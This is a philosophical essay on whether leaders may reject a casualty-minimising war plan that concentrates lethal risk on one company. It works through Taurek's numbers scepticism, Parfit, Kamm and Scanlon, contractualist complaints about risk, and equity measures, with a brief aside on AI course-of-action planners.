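# Fewest total deaths or fairly shared risk in choosing war plans

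## The question, with a worked example

A casualty-minimising plan is the plan with the lowest expected number of deaths among those that reach the same military objective. Before an operation, a headquarters staff normally gives the commander several candidate plans to choose from, which soldiers call courses of action. A plan can lower the total number of deaths by putting most of the danger on one unit, or on the civilians of one town, and those people may then face far more danger than they would under a plan with more expected deaths. Since about 1980, decision analysts have studied how to distribute lethal risk fairly, mostly for floods, epidemics and similar public hazards. Moral philosophers have argued for about as long over whether the number of lives should settle such choices at all.

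The question is whether a plan of this kind wrongs the people who bear the risk and, if so, whether that gives a leader a reason to reject it, even if an AI system that forecasts better than any human recommended it. An override means rejecting the plan that an adviser or planning system ranks first.

### Plan Spread and Plan Concentrated

Suppose a force of ten companies, each of 100 soldiers, must take a hill. The staff offers two plans. Under Plan Spread, all ten companies advance together, and every soldier runs a 4% risk of death. Under Plan Concentrated, only the company already holding the ground nearest the hill advances. Each of its soldiers runs a 30% risk of death, and the other 900 soldiers run none. Both plans are equally certain to take the hill and would take it on the same day, neither harms civilians, and the forecasts are correct.

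Expected deaths are the sum of every person's probability of being killed under a plan.

| | Plan Spread | Plan Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers at risk | 1,000 | 100 |
| Risk of death for each of them | 4% | 30% |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 × 0.04 = 40 | (100 × 0.30) + (900 × 0) = 30 |
| Highest risk for any one soldier | 4% | 30% |

Plan Concentrated has ten fewer expected deaths than Plan Spread, but its highest individual risk is seven and a half times as high. Moving from Spread to Concentrated lowers the risk to each of 900 soldiers by 4 percentage points, which removes 36 expected deaths, and raises the risk to each of the remaining 100 by 26 points, which adds 26, for a net reduction of ten.

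An expected total is an average over the possible outcomes. If each soldier's fate is independent of the others', between 28 and 52 soldiers would usually die under Plan Spread and between 21 and 39 under Plan Concentrated. Under the same assumption, Plan Concentrated would result in more deaths than Plan Spread a little less than one time in ten.

Plan Concentrated is an example of risk concentration, in which a few people carry a much higher probability of death than the rest. It concentrates risk on one company as well as on individuals. If the staff instead sent ten soldiers from each company up the hill, a hundred in all, each with a 30% risk of death, the individual risks would follow the same pattern, but no company would stand to lose a third of its people. Fishburn and Sarin (1991), in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, treat fairness between individuals and fairness between groups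 as separate quantities for this sort of reason.

### Adding up losses, and complaining one at a time

Anyone who prefers Plan Concentrated because 30 is less than 40 is aggregating, which means adding up different people's claims or losses so that many together can outweigh one. Steuwer (2021) sets out the standard objection in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, which is that aggregating treats benefits and burdens as if they all fell on a single being. Under Plan Concentrated, nine hundred people each get a slightly safer day and a hundred each get a much more dangerous one, but nobody on the hill experiences 36 fewer expected deaths.

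The alternative is to compare complaints. A complaint is one person's objection to a plan, measured by how much worse off that person would be under it than under the other plan. A soldier in the exposed company has a complaint of 26 percentage points against Plan Concentrated (a 30% risk instead of 4%). A soldier in any other company has a complaint of 4 points against Plan Spread (4% instead of 0%). Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists start from these complaints and consider each person's separately.

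The size of a complaint depends on whether one measures it by chances or by results. *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens 2014) shows the difference using a grid with a row for every person and a column for every way events might turn out. To judge the plan ex ante, one works out what each row is worth to the person in it and then combines the rows. To judge it ex post, one works out how good or bad each column is and then combines the columns. Both judgments are made before anyone acts, so the Latin terms are slightly misleading, as Bovens admits. Someone who only adds up the values gets the same total whether they start with rows or columns.

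Someone who compares complaints gets very different results depending on whether the plans are judged ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, judged by each person's chances before the outcome is known, the largest complaint against Concentrated is 26 percentage points and the largest against Spread is 4. Ex post, judged by what actually happens to people, whoever they turn out to be, the largest complaint against each plan is the same, a death. Somebody is almost certain to die under either plan (the chance that everyone survives is below one in a trillion for both), and a soldier who dies after running a 4% risk has lost as much as one who dies after running a 30% risk. The plans then differ only in how many people would have that complaint, about 40 under Spread and about 30 under Concentrated.

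An ex ante judgement also depends on when the soldiers' chances are assessed. If the commander drew the exposed company by lot, then before the draw every soldier in the force would face a one-in-ten chance of a 30% risk, or 3% overall, which is better than the 4% each faces under Plan Spread. After the draw, a hundred of them would face 30%. The same ambiguity appears in a medical case that Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, takes from a 1996 survey by Ubel and colleagues. A health service can give a cheap drug to everyone or a stronger one to a randomly chosen half of the population, with slightly more survivors expected from the stronger drug. In Bovens's illustrative numbers, survival is 70% without treatment, 80% with the cheap drug, and a little over 90% with the strong one. Decision theorists tended to favour the strong drug, while prospective jurors and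 medical ethicists tended to favour the cheap one. Bovens suggests that one group may be assessing people's chances before the randomisation and the other after it, and he finds no error of reasoning in those who assess them afterwards. In Plan Concentrated as described, the company's position settles who goes, so there was no draw before which the soldiers' chances were equal.

### What a total leaves out

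Two more plans could take the same hill. One gives all 1,000 soldiers a 3% risk of death. The other sends 30 named soldiers to certain death and keeps everyone else safe. Both have 30 expected deaths, as does Plan Concentrated. A planner told only to minimise expected deaths must score all three equally, because moving a percentage point of risk from one soldier to another does not change the total. Even knowing every soldier's exact risk would not break the tie, so the planner could only pick at random or use a tie-breaking rule that ignores who bears the danger. If the plan with certain deaths required 29 soldiers to die instead of 30, the planner would have to rank it first.

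Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, give a civilian example. A hurricane threatens two cities of fifty people each and would kill everyone in the city it hit. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city or divide it between the two. Suppose the chance of a strike is 20%, equally likely to fall on either city. If one city gets all the money, its residents are safe and the residents of the other face a 10% risk; if the cities share the money, all hundred people face a 5% risk. Either way, there is a 10% chance that exactly fifty people die and a 90% chance that nobody does. The two options therefore have the same expected deaths and the same spread of possible death tolls, yet Gajdos and colleagues judge the shared budget better on grounds of equity. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, had already objected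 that two commonly used indicators, expected fatalities and average risk per person, "do not promote equity".

A different formula can put the missing information back in. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, call minimising expected deaths the utilitarian objective and point out that there are several others. One formula Bovens uses takes the square root of each person's prospects, averages the roots and squares the result, which lowers a plan's score when prospects are unequal. Applied to chances of survival on the hill, it breaks the three-way tie, giving 0.970 to the plan with 3% for everyone, 0.968 to Plan Concentrated and 0.941 to the plan with thirty doomed soldiers.

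Plan Spread, however, scores only 0.960 on the same formula. A mild dislike of unequal risk is therefore enough to prefer Spread to the certain death of thirty people, even though Spread has ten more expected deaths, but not enough to prefer it to Plan Concentrated. Bovens's formula has a parameter for how much inequality matters, set at 0.5 above, and it has to be raised to about 1.8 before Spread comes out ahead. Someone who objects to Plan Concentrated because the risks are unequal must object quite strongly or have some further reason.

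Not everyone wants risk spread out. Keeney showed that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. If thirty soldiers are certain to die, the toll is exactly thirty, but if a thousand people each face an independent 3% risk, forty could die. A later technical note in the same journal, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to choose between the certain loss of one life among N and an independent risk of 1/N for each person. A majority leaned towards avoiding catastrophe rather than towards equity. However, the life in that question was "as yet unidentified", so we can learn little from the answers about whether people would put the risk on a company they could name.

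### Worse overall, wrong to someone, and right to reject

Three different claims tend to run together when people object to a plan like Concentrated.

One is that the plan is worse overall. This claim requires a ranking of plans, which the scores above try to provide. Spread ranks worse if only expected deaths count, but Concentrated ranks worse if equality is given enough weight. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) combines the number of deaths, the fairness of the eventual deaths and the fairness of the process that leads to them into a single measure, so a ranking can reflect all three.

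Whether a plan wrongs someone depends on what the commander owes to a particular soldier, so a plan can rank lower than another without wronging anyone. Suppose a hundred well-informed volunteers, under no pressure, offer to take the hill at a 45% risk each. The expected toll is 45, worse than Plan Spread, but it is hard to name anyone whom the plan wrongs. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares two options that each have an expected loss of a sixth of a death. You must either point a six-chamber revolver holding one round at a person and pull the trigger once, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Zameska argues that a contractualist who judges ex post should still choose the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and can demand a justification, while the box may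 contain nobody to whom one could owe anything. The argument shows how two options could have the same expected loss but differ in whom they wrong. It will not persuade readers who doubt that wrongness is a matter of justification to actual people. Nor does it distinguish Spread from Concentrated, since all 1,000 soldiers exist.

The claim that a leader should reject the plan needs still more support. Even if Plan Concentrated wrongs a hundred soldiers, saving ten lives might outweigh the wrong, and the commander might have to give the order and owe the company something for it afterwards. A commander can also have excellent grounds to reject a plan that wrongs nobody, for instance because the exposed company contains the force's only engineers.

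### The superior adviser is an assumption

The evidence on real AI planners concerns much narrower work than choosing how to fight a war. In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, the best AI tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. *The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, adds that the vendor had cleaned and normalised the data beforehand and that the exercise was a two-week sprint. Viability here means that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force, and it does not measure how many soldiers would die.

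The AI strategist's clear superiority is therefore an assumption of the question. The assumption is useful because it removes doubt about the forecast, the easiest ground for overriding the AI. The ethical problem would arise even without an AI. If an expert human staff gave the commander the same two plans, the projected deaths would be the same, and so would the complaints of the soldiers in the exposed company. The officials in the hurricane case face the same choice without an AI.

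The cases that follow test different parts of the question. A drug that can save either one patient or five tests whether numbers count at all. Scanlon's transmitter room and the vaccine cases test how risk changes a complaint. The bomber lottery and Calais in 1940 test what a fair draw or a military purpose can justify to people sent to near-certain death. The flying bombs of 1944 test whether a government may shift danger from one part of its population to another, and the French railways test whether it may kill an ally's civilians to save more lives later. Kosovo and Gaza test how soldiers' lives weigh against those of foreign civilians. The planning software case tests whether the distribution of risk is part of the calculation before a leader sees a plan.

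## One drug and six people: whether the numbers count

Plan Concentrated's only advantage is ten fewer expected deaths. If the number of deaths gives nobody a reason to choose one plan over another, that advantage is worth nothing, and a leader who rejects the plan doesn't need to explain why. The philosopher John Taurek came close to this position in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines that he has a small supply of a life-saving drug and that six people will die without it. One needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people who hear the case, which comes from Philippa Foot, think he ought to save the five.

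Taurek thinks he may save either the one or the five. This is numbers scepticism, the view that there is no duty to save the larger group merely because it is larger. He assumes that he has made no promise to any of the six and owes none of them anything as a parent, a doctor or the like. That condition matters a good deal if an army officer holds the drug.

### Why Taurek would toss a coin

Taurek calls the person who needs the whole dose David. He first considers the case where David owns the drug, and thinks David may take it himself. None of the five has a claim on it, and being five does not give them one. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his own, he could fairly ask whom they would be worse for.

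Now suppose a bystander owns the drug. Taurek argues that if David may put his own survival first, a bystander with no special obligations may take David's side. His general principle is that a third party has no duty to help C at B's expense unless B would have a duty to make that sacrifice for C. Many people think B need not give up an arm to save a stranger's life. Taurek accepts the strange consequence that a bystander who could save either B's arm or C's life may save the arm.

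He also argues from friendship. Many people who would save five strangers rather than one would still let someone give the drug to a friend instead of to five strangers. Taurek doubts that they can believe in a real duty to the five, because real duties are not so easily overridden. In his example, an army doctor has the last of the army's supply of a drug, and both five American soldiers and his friend from another country need it. The doctor must treat the soldiers, however much he would rather save his friend.

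Taurek rejects the objection that five deaths are worse than one, because nobody suffers five deaths. Each of the five stands to lose one life, as David does. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. By contrast, if a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, Taurek would rescue the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. He cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, so he does not add different people's losses together.

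When all six are strangers, Taurek would toss a coin, giving each a 50% chance of survival. He would also toss a coin to choose between saving fifty people and saving one. The coin toss leads to three expected deaths in the first case and 25.5 in the second, whereas saving the larger group would leave one dead in either case. Many readers have taken him to require the coin toss, but Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads him as saying only that he would toss it, and that a rescuer may also choose either group outright.

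### Parfit and Kavka

In his reply, *Innumerate Ethics*, Derek Parfit (1978) accepts that David may save himself but denies that this permission passes to anyone else. The permission is agent-relative, meaning that it entitles each person to favour himself in particular. David may keep the drug because he would die without it. The bystander would lose nothing by giving it to the five, so the bystander has no such excuse. The same reasoning explains why we may save a friend, since losing someone we love harms us greatly. If David is only an acquaintance, Parfit suggests, we should conclude that we ought to save the five.

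I think this reply succeeds, and it applies directly to the hill. A soldier in the exposed company may justifiably prefer Plan Spread because his own life is at stake, but that justification isn't available to a commander who stays at headquarters. If the commander prefers Spread, he needs a reason that someone with no personal stake could accept.

Parfit also thinks the idea of a sum of suffering is clear. Fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, and Taurek doesn't object to that comparison. Parfit thinks "more suffering" means the same thing when the fifty headaches belong to fifty people. Taurek may mean only that the pains of different people cannot together make an outcome worse, however much pain there is. That is a moral claim, and the only other person Parfit can think of who accepts it is C. S. Lewis.

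Gregory Kavka objects in *The numbers should count* (1979) that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent judgements. If numbers do not count, saving David is exactly as good as saving Ann, and also exactly as good as saving Ann and Ben. But saving Ann and Ben is better than saving Ann alone, since Ben gains and nobody loses. Kavka argues that Taurek must either deny that saving an extra person is an improvement when nobody loses, or give up the ordinary logic of "as good as". Jonathan Glover pressed a similar point against Elizabeth Anscombe, who held a view like Taurek's. Pomona College's *Yes Numbers Count* (2019) summarises the problem as one person on a rock outweighing an empty rock, while two people on a rock only equal one.

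Muñoz uses the idea of parity to describe how Taurek could avoid this problem. Two options are on a par when neither is better but they are good in different ways, so one cannot replace the other in every comparison. David's death and Ann's death might be on a par because one is a loss to David and the other a loss to Ann. Saving Ben as well as Ann would then be better than saving Ann alone, but not better than saving David. Muñoz points out that Parfit and Kamm, both opponents of Taurek, accept something like parity between lives.

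### Whether one more person breaks a tie

Frances Kamm and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon want to justify saving the larger group without adding up people's losses. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, sets out their argument using an example with three people.

If only Alan needs medicine, you must save him. If Bob needs it too and you can save only one of them, you may save either, because Bob's claim balances Alan's. Now suppose Christine also needs the medicine, and you can save her along with Bob. If you may still save either Alan alone or the other two, Christine can complain that her life has made no difference to the choice. So her claim has to break the tie, and you must save Bob and Christine.

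Doggett answers that Christine does make a difference even on Taurek's view. You may now save her, which you could not do before she came, and if you save Bob you must save her as well. Kamm and Scanlon's own view puts some people in a similar position. On their view you already had to save Bob and Christine, so if Diane joins them, her arrival does not change which group you must save, yet nobody concludes that Diane counts for nothing. Doggett's point seems right to me. Kamm and Scanlon need Christine to make a particular kind of difference, and people who do not already think the larger group should be saved have no reason to grant that she must make it.

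Michael Otsuka objects that the argument brings in aggregation after all. Neither Bob's claim nor Christine's is stronger than Alan's, so Alan loses only when someone weighs their two claims together against his. Scanlon had offered contractualism as a clear alternative to utilitarianism, but Thom Brooks points out that if Otsuka is right, it is not one in rescue cases. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon himself as writing in 2002 that the part of his book on this question seemed to him the "least satisfactory".

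Both sides also appeal to equality. Parfit ends his reply, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek thinks that a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person. Muñoz tests both claims by comparing moral principles with voting rules. Under majority rule, swapping two voters' names never changes the result, so no voter has special power. The same is true of unanimity rule, which gives every voter a veto. Saving the greater number resembles majority rule, and Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, since a single person on the other side can block a duty to save the many. Both treat people as equals. Under majority rule, one changed vote also always breaks a tie, and Kamm and Scanlon need this property. Muñoz argues that equality does not require it, since a two-thirds majority rule lacks it too, and few people would call such a rule unequal.

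Muñoz calls Taurek's view extreme, "bordering on incredible", but he conjectures that no argument from premises both sides accept will settle whether numbers count. If he is right, equal regard for all 1,000 soldiers on the hill does not by itself require or forbid the commander to choose the plan with 30 expected deaths.

### Comparing people one at a time can go in a circle

In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka rejects the tie-breaking argument without siding with Taurek, and criticizes comparing claims only in pairs. In one example, four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer has three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores both arms and more pills do nothing. For the fourth, the first pill restores one arm, the second the other arm, and the third a leg.

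In the starting plan, each of the first three people gets one pill. Moving one of those pills to the fourth person would save one limb, but somebody else would lose two, so a rescuer who compares individuals should refuse. The same reasoning counts against moving the second pill and then the third. But compared directly with the starting plan, giving the fourth person all three pills would save that person three limbs, and no one else would lose more than two, so the rescuer should prefer it. Every option is therefore worse than some other. Otsuka thinks this problem arises for Scanlon's view as well as Taurek's.

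In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen reports Kirsten Meyer's reply that the rescuer need not rank the benefits by size, because all four people start equally badly off and every benefit is serious. Meyer says the rescuer should use a procedure that gives each person a chance. Cohen objects that when two people face serious harms and one harm is much worse, it still seems right to prevent the worse one.

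A headquarters could face the same difficulty. Suppose three companies of 100 soldiers can divide the danger of an attack in three ways.

| | First company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Plan Y | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Plan Z | 30% | 0% | 10% |

Each plan has 40 expected deaths. Between X and Y, the largest complaint against X is 30 percentage points (from the third company) and the largest against Y is 20 (from the second), so Y wins. By the same test, Z beats Y and X beats Z. A commander who always switched to the plan with the smaller maximum complaint could keep switching indefinitely. Measuring each complaint against the plan that would have been best for that person removes the cycle here, since the largest complaint against each plan is then 30 points and the three tie. But this changes the method, so anyone who wants to reject a plan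 because of one group's complaint has to say which version they are using.

### Weighted lotteries

In 2004, Jens Timmermann proposed a compromise between tossing a coin and saving the five. The rescuer holds a lottery in which each person has the same chance of being picked. With six people, the rescuer could roll a die. If David's number comes up, he gets the drug. If one of the five is picked, that person gets a fifth of the drug, which leaves enough for the other four. *Save the Five*, a paper that argues against Taurek, gives the chances as five-sixths for the five and one-sixth for David.

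| | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Roll the die | 17% | 83% | 1.67 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Save David | 100% | 0% | 5 |

Rolling the die gives David some chance of being saved, but it adds two-thirds of an expected death compared with saving the five. The increase stays small however large the other group becomes. With one person against n, the expected number of deaths is 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than two. With one against fifty, it is 1.96, compared with 25.5 for a coin toss.

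The weighted lottery is a less attractive compromise when the groups are similar in size. Suppose a rescuer can save either 40 people or 30 others. Saving the 40 leaves 30 dead. A coin toss leaves 35 dead on average, and the weighted lottery leaves 34.3, which is almost as many.

Scanlon accepts that everyone's presence has some effect in a weighted lottery, but he still rejects the lottery. In the passage that Doggett quotes, Scanlon says that the rescuer has already taken full account of the importance of saving the one person, so there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Parfit sees some merit in giving everyone a chance but thinks that five lives outweigh it. He says that David's position is bad luck, and that making the result depend on more luck does not remove it. These replies are persuasive if the five have the stronger case to begin with. Sceptics about numbers deny that,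 so the lottery remains an option for them.

### The island and its boat

Taurek knew that his view would look absurd if a public official acted on it. In his example, a volcano erupts on an island where many people have gathered at the north end and a handful at the south. The only Coast Guard ship is midway between them. The captain accepts Taurek's argument, tosses a coin and sails south, and the government and the press are furious.

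Taurek is willing to grant that the captain must go north at once, but he traces that duty to who owns the ship. If a private owner went south first because his friends were there, most people would not accuse him of violating a duty. They would accuse a Coast Guard captain who did the same, because the ship is not his and everyone on the island has an equal claim on it. The captain must therefore follow a policy that all of them could have agreed to in advance.

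If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, everyone has reason to agree that the ship should save as many as possible. Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) gives an example in which people move about the island unpredictably, and eighty are at one end and twenty at the other when the volcano erupts. Saving the larger group gives each islander an 80% chance of being saved. A coin toss would give each of them 50%, and a weighted lottery 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The policy uses the numbers only to raise each person's own chances, so nobody has to agree that their death would matter less than the deaths of several others.

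The justification fails once people know where they will be. Suppose the eighty live in the north and the twenty in the south. The same policy now gives every northerner a 100% chance of rescue and every southerner none, yet all of them must pay equally for the ship. Taurek says the southerners might still join if they could get nothing better. With more bargaining power, they could hold out for an equal chance, a lower payment or some benefit elsewhere. If the northerners answered that morality favours the larger number, he would call it sophistry. He thinks it would be "less hypocritical" simply to force the minority to comply.

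Taurek adds a complication in a footnote. The ship may be one of many things the island's government buys for everyone, and the southerners may have benefited greatly from the others. He doubts that anyone can find a clear argument in this, and says it leads back to questions about the moral basis of government.

Parfit accepts that the southerners have a grievance but proposes a different remedy, in which the larger group pays the smaller group's share. He points out that if paying were enough to earn a chance of rescue, someone who stood to lose only an umbrella could demand a coin toss to decide between saving it and saving five lives.

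*Save the Five* tries to do without the agreement. It assumes that a rescuer ought to raise a person's chance of survival whenever nobody else's prospects would change. Suppose a die has already assigned one of six strangers to a small island and the other five to a large one, and the rescuer does not know the result. Sending the ship to the large island gives each stranger a five-sixths chance of survival, and sending it to the small one gives each a one-sixth chance. Now let the rescuer choose an island for each person separately, which makes 64 combinations. Any combination that leaves someone with a one-sixth chance could be changed to give that person five-sixths without altering anyone else's chance. The only combination that cannot be improved in this way sends the ship to the large island for everyone.

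A follower of Taurek can reply that things are different when the rescuer knows who is where. But learning that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order hardly seems enough to cancel a duty to save five people, and learning their name or seeing a photograph seems little better. *Save the Five* concludes that Taurek's permission holds, at best, when the rescuer knows the six people well but has no special concern for any of them.

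If this is right, it weakens any use of Taurek against Plan Concentrated. A headquarters that knows its soldiers only as names on a list would put each soldier's risk under Concentrated at 3%, just as it would before a draw by lot. That is lower than the risk under Spread. However, the argument assumes that only the rescuer's knowledge matters. The soldiers in the exposed company know where they are, and their own risk is 30%, so the 3% figure does not justify the plan to them.

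### Is an army like the boat?

In some respects it is. A commander does not own the force and may not spare a company because a friend serves in it. Many soldiers also join before they know which unit they will serve in or where it will be on a given day, so a standing policy of choosing the plan with the fewest expected deaths might improve everyone's chances of survival.

Whether it does depends on who faces the danger each time. Suppose the force has to take ten hills like the one in the example, with replacements keeping every company at full strength. If it uses Plan Spread each time, a soldier has a 33.5% chance of being killed over the whole campaign (1 − 0.96¹⁰). If it uses Plan Concentrated with a different company each time, each soldier attacks once and has a 30% chance of being killed. Everyone does better under Concentrated and could agree to it in advance. But if the same company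 attacks every time, its original members have a 97% chance of being killed (1 − 0.7¹⁰) while the rest of the force stays safe. Those original members are in the position of the southerners. An infantry company or a bomb-disposal unit may know from the first day that the policy will favour others.

The islanders bought the ship to save themselves, whereas a country maintains an army for purposes that include putting soldiers in danger. Conscripts may not have agreed to any of this. Taurek's captain also leaves people in danger from the volcano, while the commander on the hill orders people into danger.

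One could instead appeal to what soldiers would have agreed to without knowing their positions. In a note to *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz follows Kamm in warning that such reasoning may prove too much, because it seems to rule out the doctrine of double effect, which even many of Taurek's critics accept. According to that doctrine, intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen.

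Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argue from what a commander owes the troops. In their 2006 case, which Muñoz discusses, a commander can get armour to only one of two outposts under fire, one with a single soldier and the other with five, and any soldier without armour will die. The three say that the commander owes armour to all six and, since that is impossible, should come as close as possible to an equal distribution by sending it to the five. Muñoz objects that the soldiers' equal importance does not imply a duty to spread a good widely. In the hill case, the principle of equal distribution might also favour Plan Spread, which gives every soldier the same 96% chance of survival. Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman would probably resist that use of it, because they hold that a chance of a good is not itself a good.

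A state resembles the boat less closely when civilians are at risk. People generally know whether they live near a border, a port or a railway yard, so residents of the smaller town will not see a policy of accepting danger for their town as an equal bargain. A state's duty of equal concern, which is to give each citizen's safety the same consideration, does not decide between Parfit and Taurek, because each can claim to satisfy it. Foreign civilians resemble the islanders even less, since they have no share in the boat. Taurek does consider a rescue ship that its owners lend to a poorer island nearby. He grants that the people there have no property rights in it, but he still doubts that always sending it to the more populous port would show equal concern for each of them.

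### How far this supports an override

If numbers scepticism is true, a leader may either reject or accept the casualty-minimising plan, and nothing in Taurek's argument shows that accepting it would wrong the exposed company. The permission is also far too wide. If the numbers alone give a leader no duty to prefer 30 deaths to 40, they give no duty to prefer 30 to 400 either.

Some sceptics avoid this result by letting numbers count only when the difference is large. Cohen attributes such a view to John Sanders and Rob Lawlor. Under the two-thirds rule from the voting comparison, for example, a rescuer would have to save five people rather than one but could choose between groups of 40 and 30, since 40 is only 57% of the total. This is a better basis for an override, although somebody would have to justify the threshold. Taurek's proviso also remains a problem, because his army doctor has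 to treat the five soldiers, and a commander has obligations to every soldier in the force.

Most philosophers do not agree with Taurek even to this extent. Otsuka (2006), in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, says that most of them accept a duty to save the greater number when death would be equally bad for each person and the rescue requires little sacrifice, though he finds that duty surprisingly hard to justify in theory. Kamm and Scanlon accept it, though they are suspicious of adding up claims. Parfit is open to the view that we should spare one person a much greater harm rather than spare any number of people much smaller harms, perhaps because that person would otherwise be the worst off. But when the harms are equal, he would save a million people rather than one.

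If the harms on the hill are deaths, each harm is equal, and these critics of aggregation have reason to join the utilitarians in choosing 30 deaths over 40. Their disagreement with the utilitarians affects the choice of plan only if the risks themselves also count as harms. In that case, an exposed soldier has a much larger complaint than anyone else in the force, so the commander can reject Plan Concentrated and still agree that the five should have had the drug.

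## Scanlon's transmitter room and the vaccine cases: complaints about risk

A soldier who runs a 30% risk of death will probably survive. Contractualists have to decide whether he can object to the risk itself, or only to his death if he dies. T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the main statement of contractualism, at first thought that outcomes count rather than risks, but later changed his mind.

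In Scanlon's theory, people may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally. They may not object on behalf of a group or because the world would contain less happiness. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) also quotes Scanlon as saying that it is unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you when every alternative would burden someone else much more. In practice, this means finding the strongest individual complaint against each option and choosing the option for which that complaint is weakest.

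### Jones and the football match

Jones, who works at a television station, has had an accident and is lying in the transmitter room, suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching. If each viewer's annoyance is a millionth as bad as Jones's pain, two million viewers together have twice as much to complain about as he does, so anyone who adds up complaints has to leave him there. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him, because no single viewer has a complaint remotely as strong as his.

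Jones's case doesn't settle a choice between deaths. Every soldier who dies loses his life, so a commander who looks only at outcomes isn't weighing one person's large loss against many people's small ones. A contractualist who would readily interrupt the match still needs a further argument, such as Kamm and Scanlon's tie-breaker, to prefer 30 deaths to 40. To use Jones's case against Plan Concentrated, one would have to show that an extra 26 percentage points of risk is like his electric shocks and that 4 points is like missing 15 minutes of football, but few people would run a 4% risk of death to watch a match.

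### Three vaccines

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) examines how strong complaints about risk are. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) combines Frick's examples into a single choice. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of three vaccines.

| | What happens | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
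|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial vaccine | Every child survives with one leg paralysed for life | 0 | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| Risky vaccine | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none | 1,000 | A 0.1% risk of death | A death |
| Selective vaccine | It protects 999,000 children fully and fails for 1,000 known children | 1,000 | Certain death | A death |

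On the ex ante view, the strength of a complaint about risk is that of a complaint about the harm itself, discounted by the harm's probability. A 0.1% risk of death gives a child a much weaker complaint than certain paralysis does, so the risky vaccine is best and the selective one worst. On the ex post view, we look ahead to the outcome. With a million children, at least one child is practically certain to die under the risky vaccine, and that child will have lost far more than a child with a paralysed leg. The partial vaccine is therefore best, and the other two are about equally bad.

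Frick thinks the ex post view misses an important difference between the vaccines. With the risky vaccine, "we know that someone will die", whereas with the selective vaccine, "there is someone whom we know will die". The expected number of deaths is the same for both, as it was for the two war plans, one giving every soldier a 3% risk of death and the other sending thirty named soldiers to certain death. The ex ante view explains why many people see a large moral difference between such options.

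Frick's main argument for the ex ante view starts with one child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The partial vaccine gives her 8, and the risky one gives her an expected 9.99 (0.999 × 10). Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children, so if we choose the risky vaccine, we can tell every family, whatever happens, that we did what was best for their child given what we knew. We couldn't say that to any family if we chose the partial vaccine. Scanlon later adopted the ex ante view and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

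The argument works because every child prefers the same vaccine. Under Plan Concentrated, the exposed company and the rest of the force want different plans from the start, so no plan is best for each soldier. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* deals with routine activities with this structure, where one can't break the decision down into identical gambles.

### Somebody is going to step on the mine

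Sophia Reibetanz Moreau gave an early counterexample to the ex ante view. One hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can use the mine detector, but going out in the bad weather would give you pneumonia. The injury from the mine is ten times as bad as pneumonia. Ex ante, each labourer has a 1% risk of that injury, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and the view permits you to stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is plainly wrong, because one labourer will suffer the whole injury, and not knowing which one is no reason to discount it.

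Frick replies with the case of Clara, the only child who needs a vaccine. If she takes the risky one and dies, she has no complaint, because it was the sensible choice. Yet on the ex post view, a child who dies in the mass vaccination does have a complaint, and the only difference is that somebody else would probably have died if she had lived. Frick sees this as hidden aggregation, because one child's complaint gains strength from what happens to other children in other possible outcomes.

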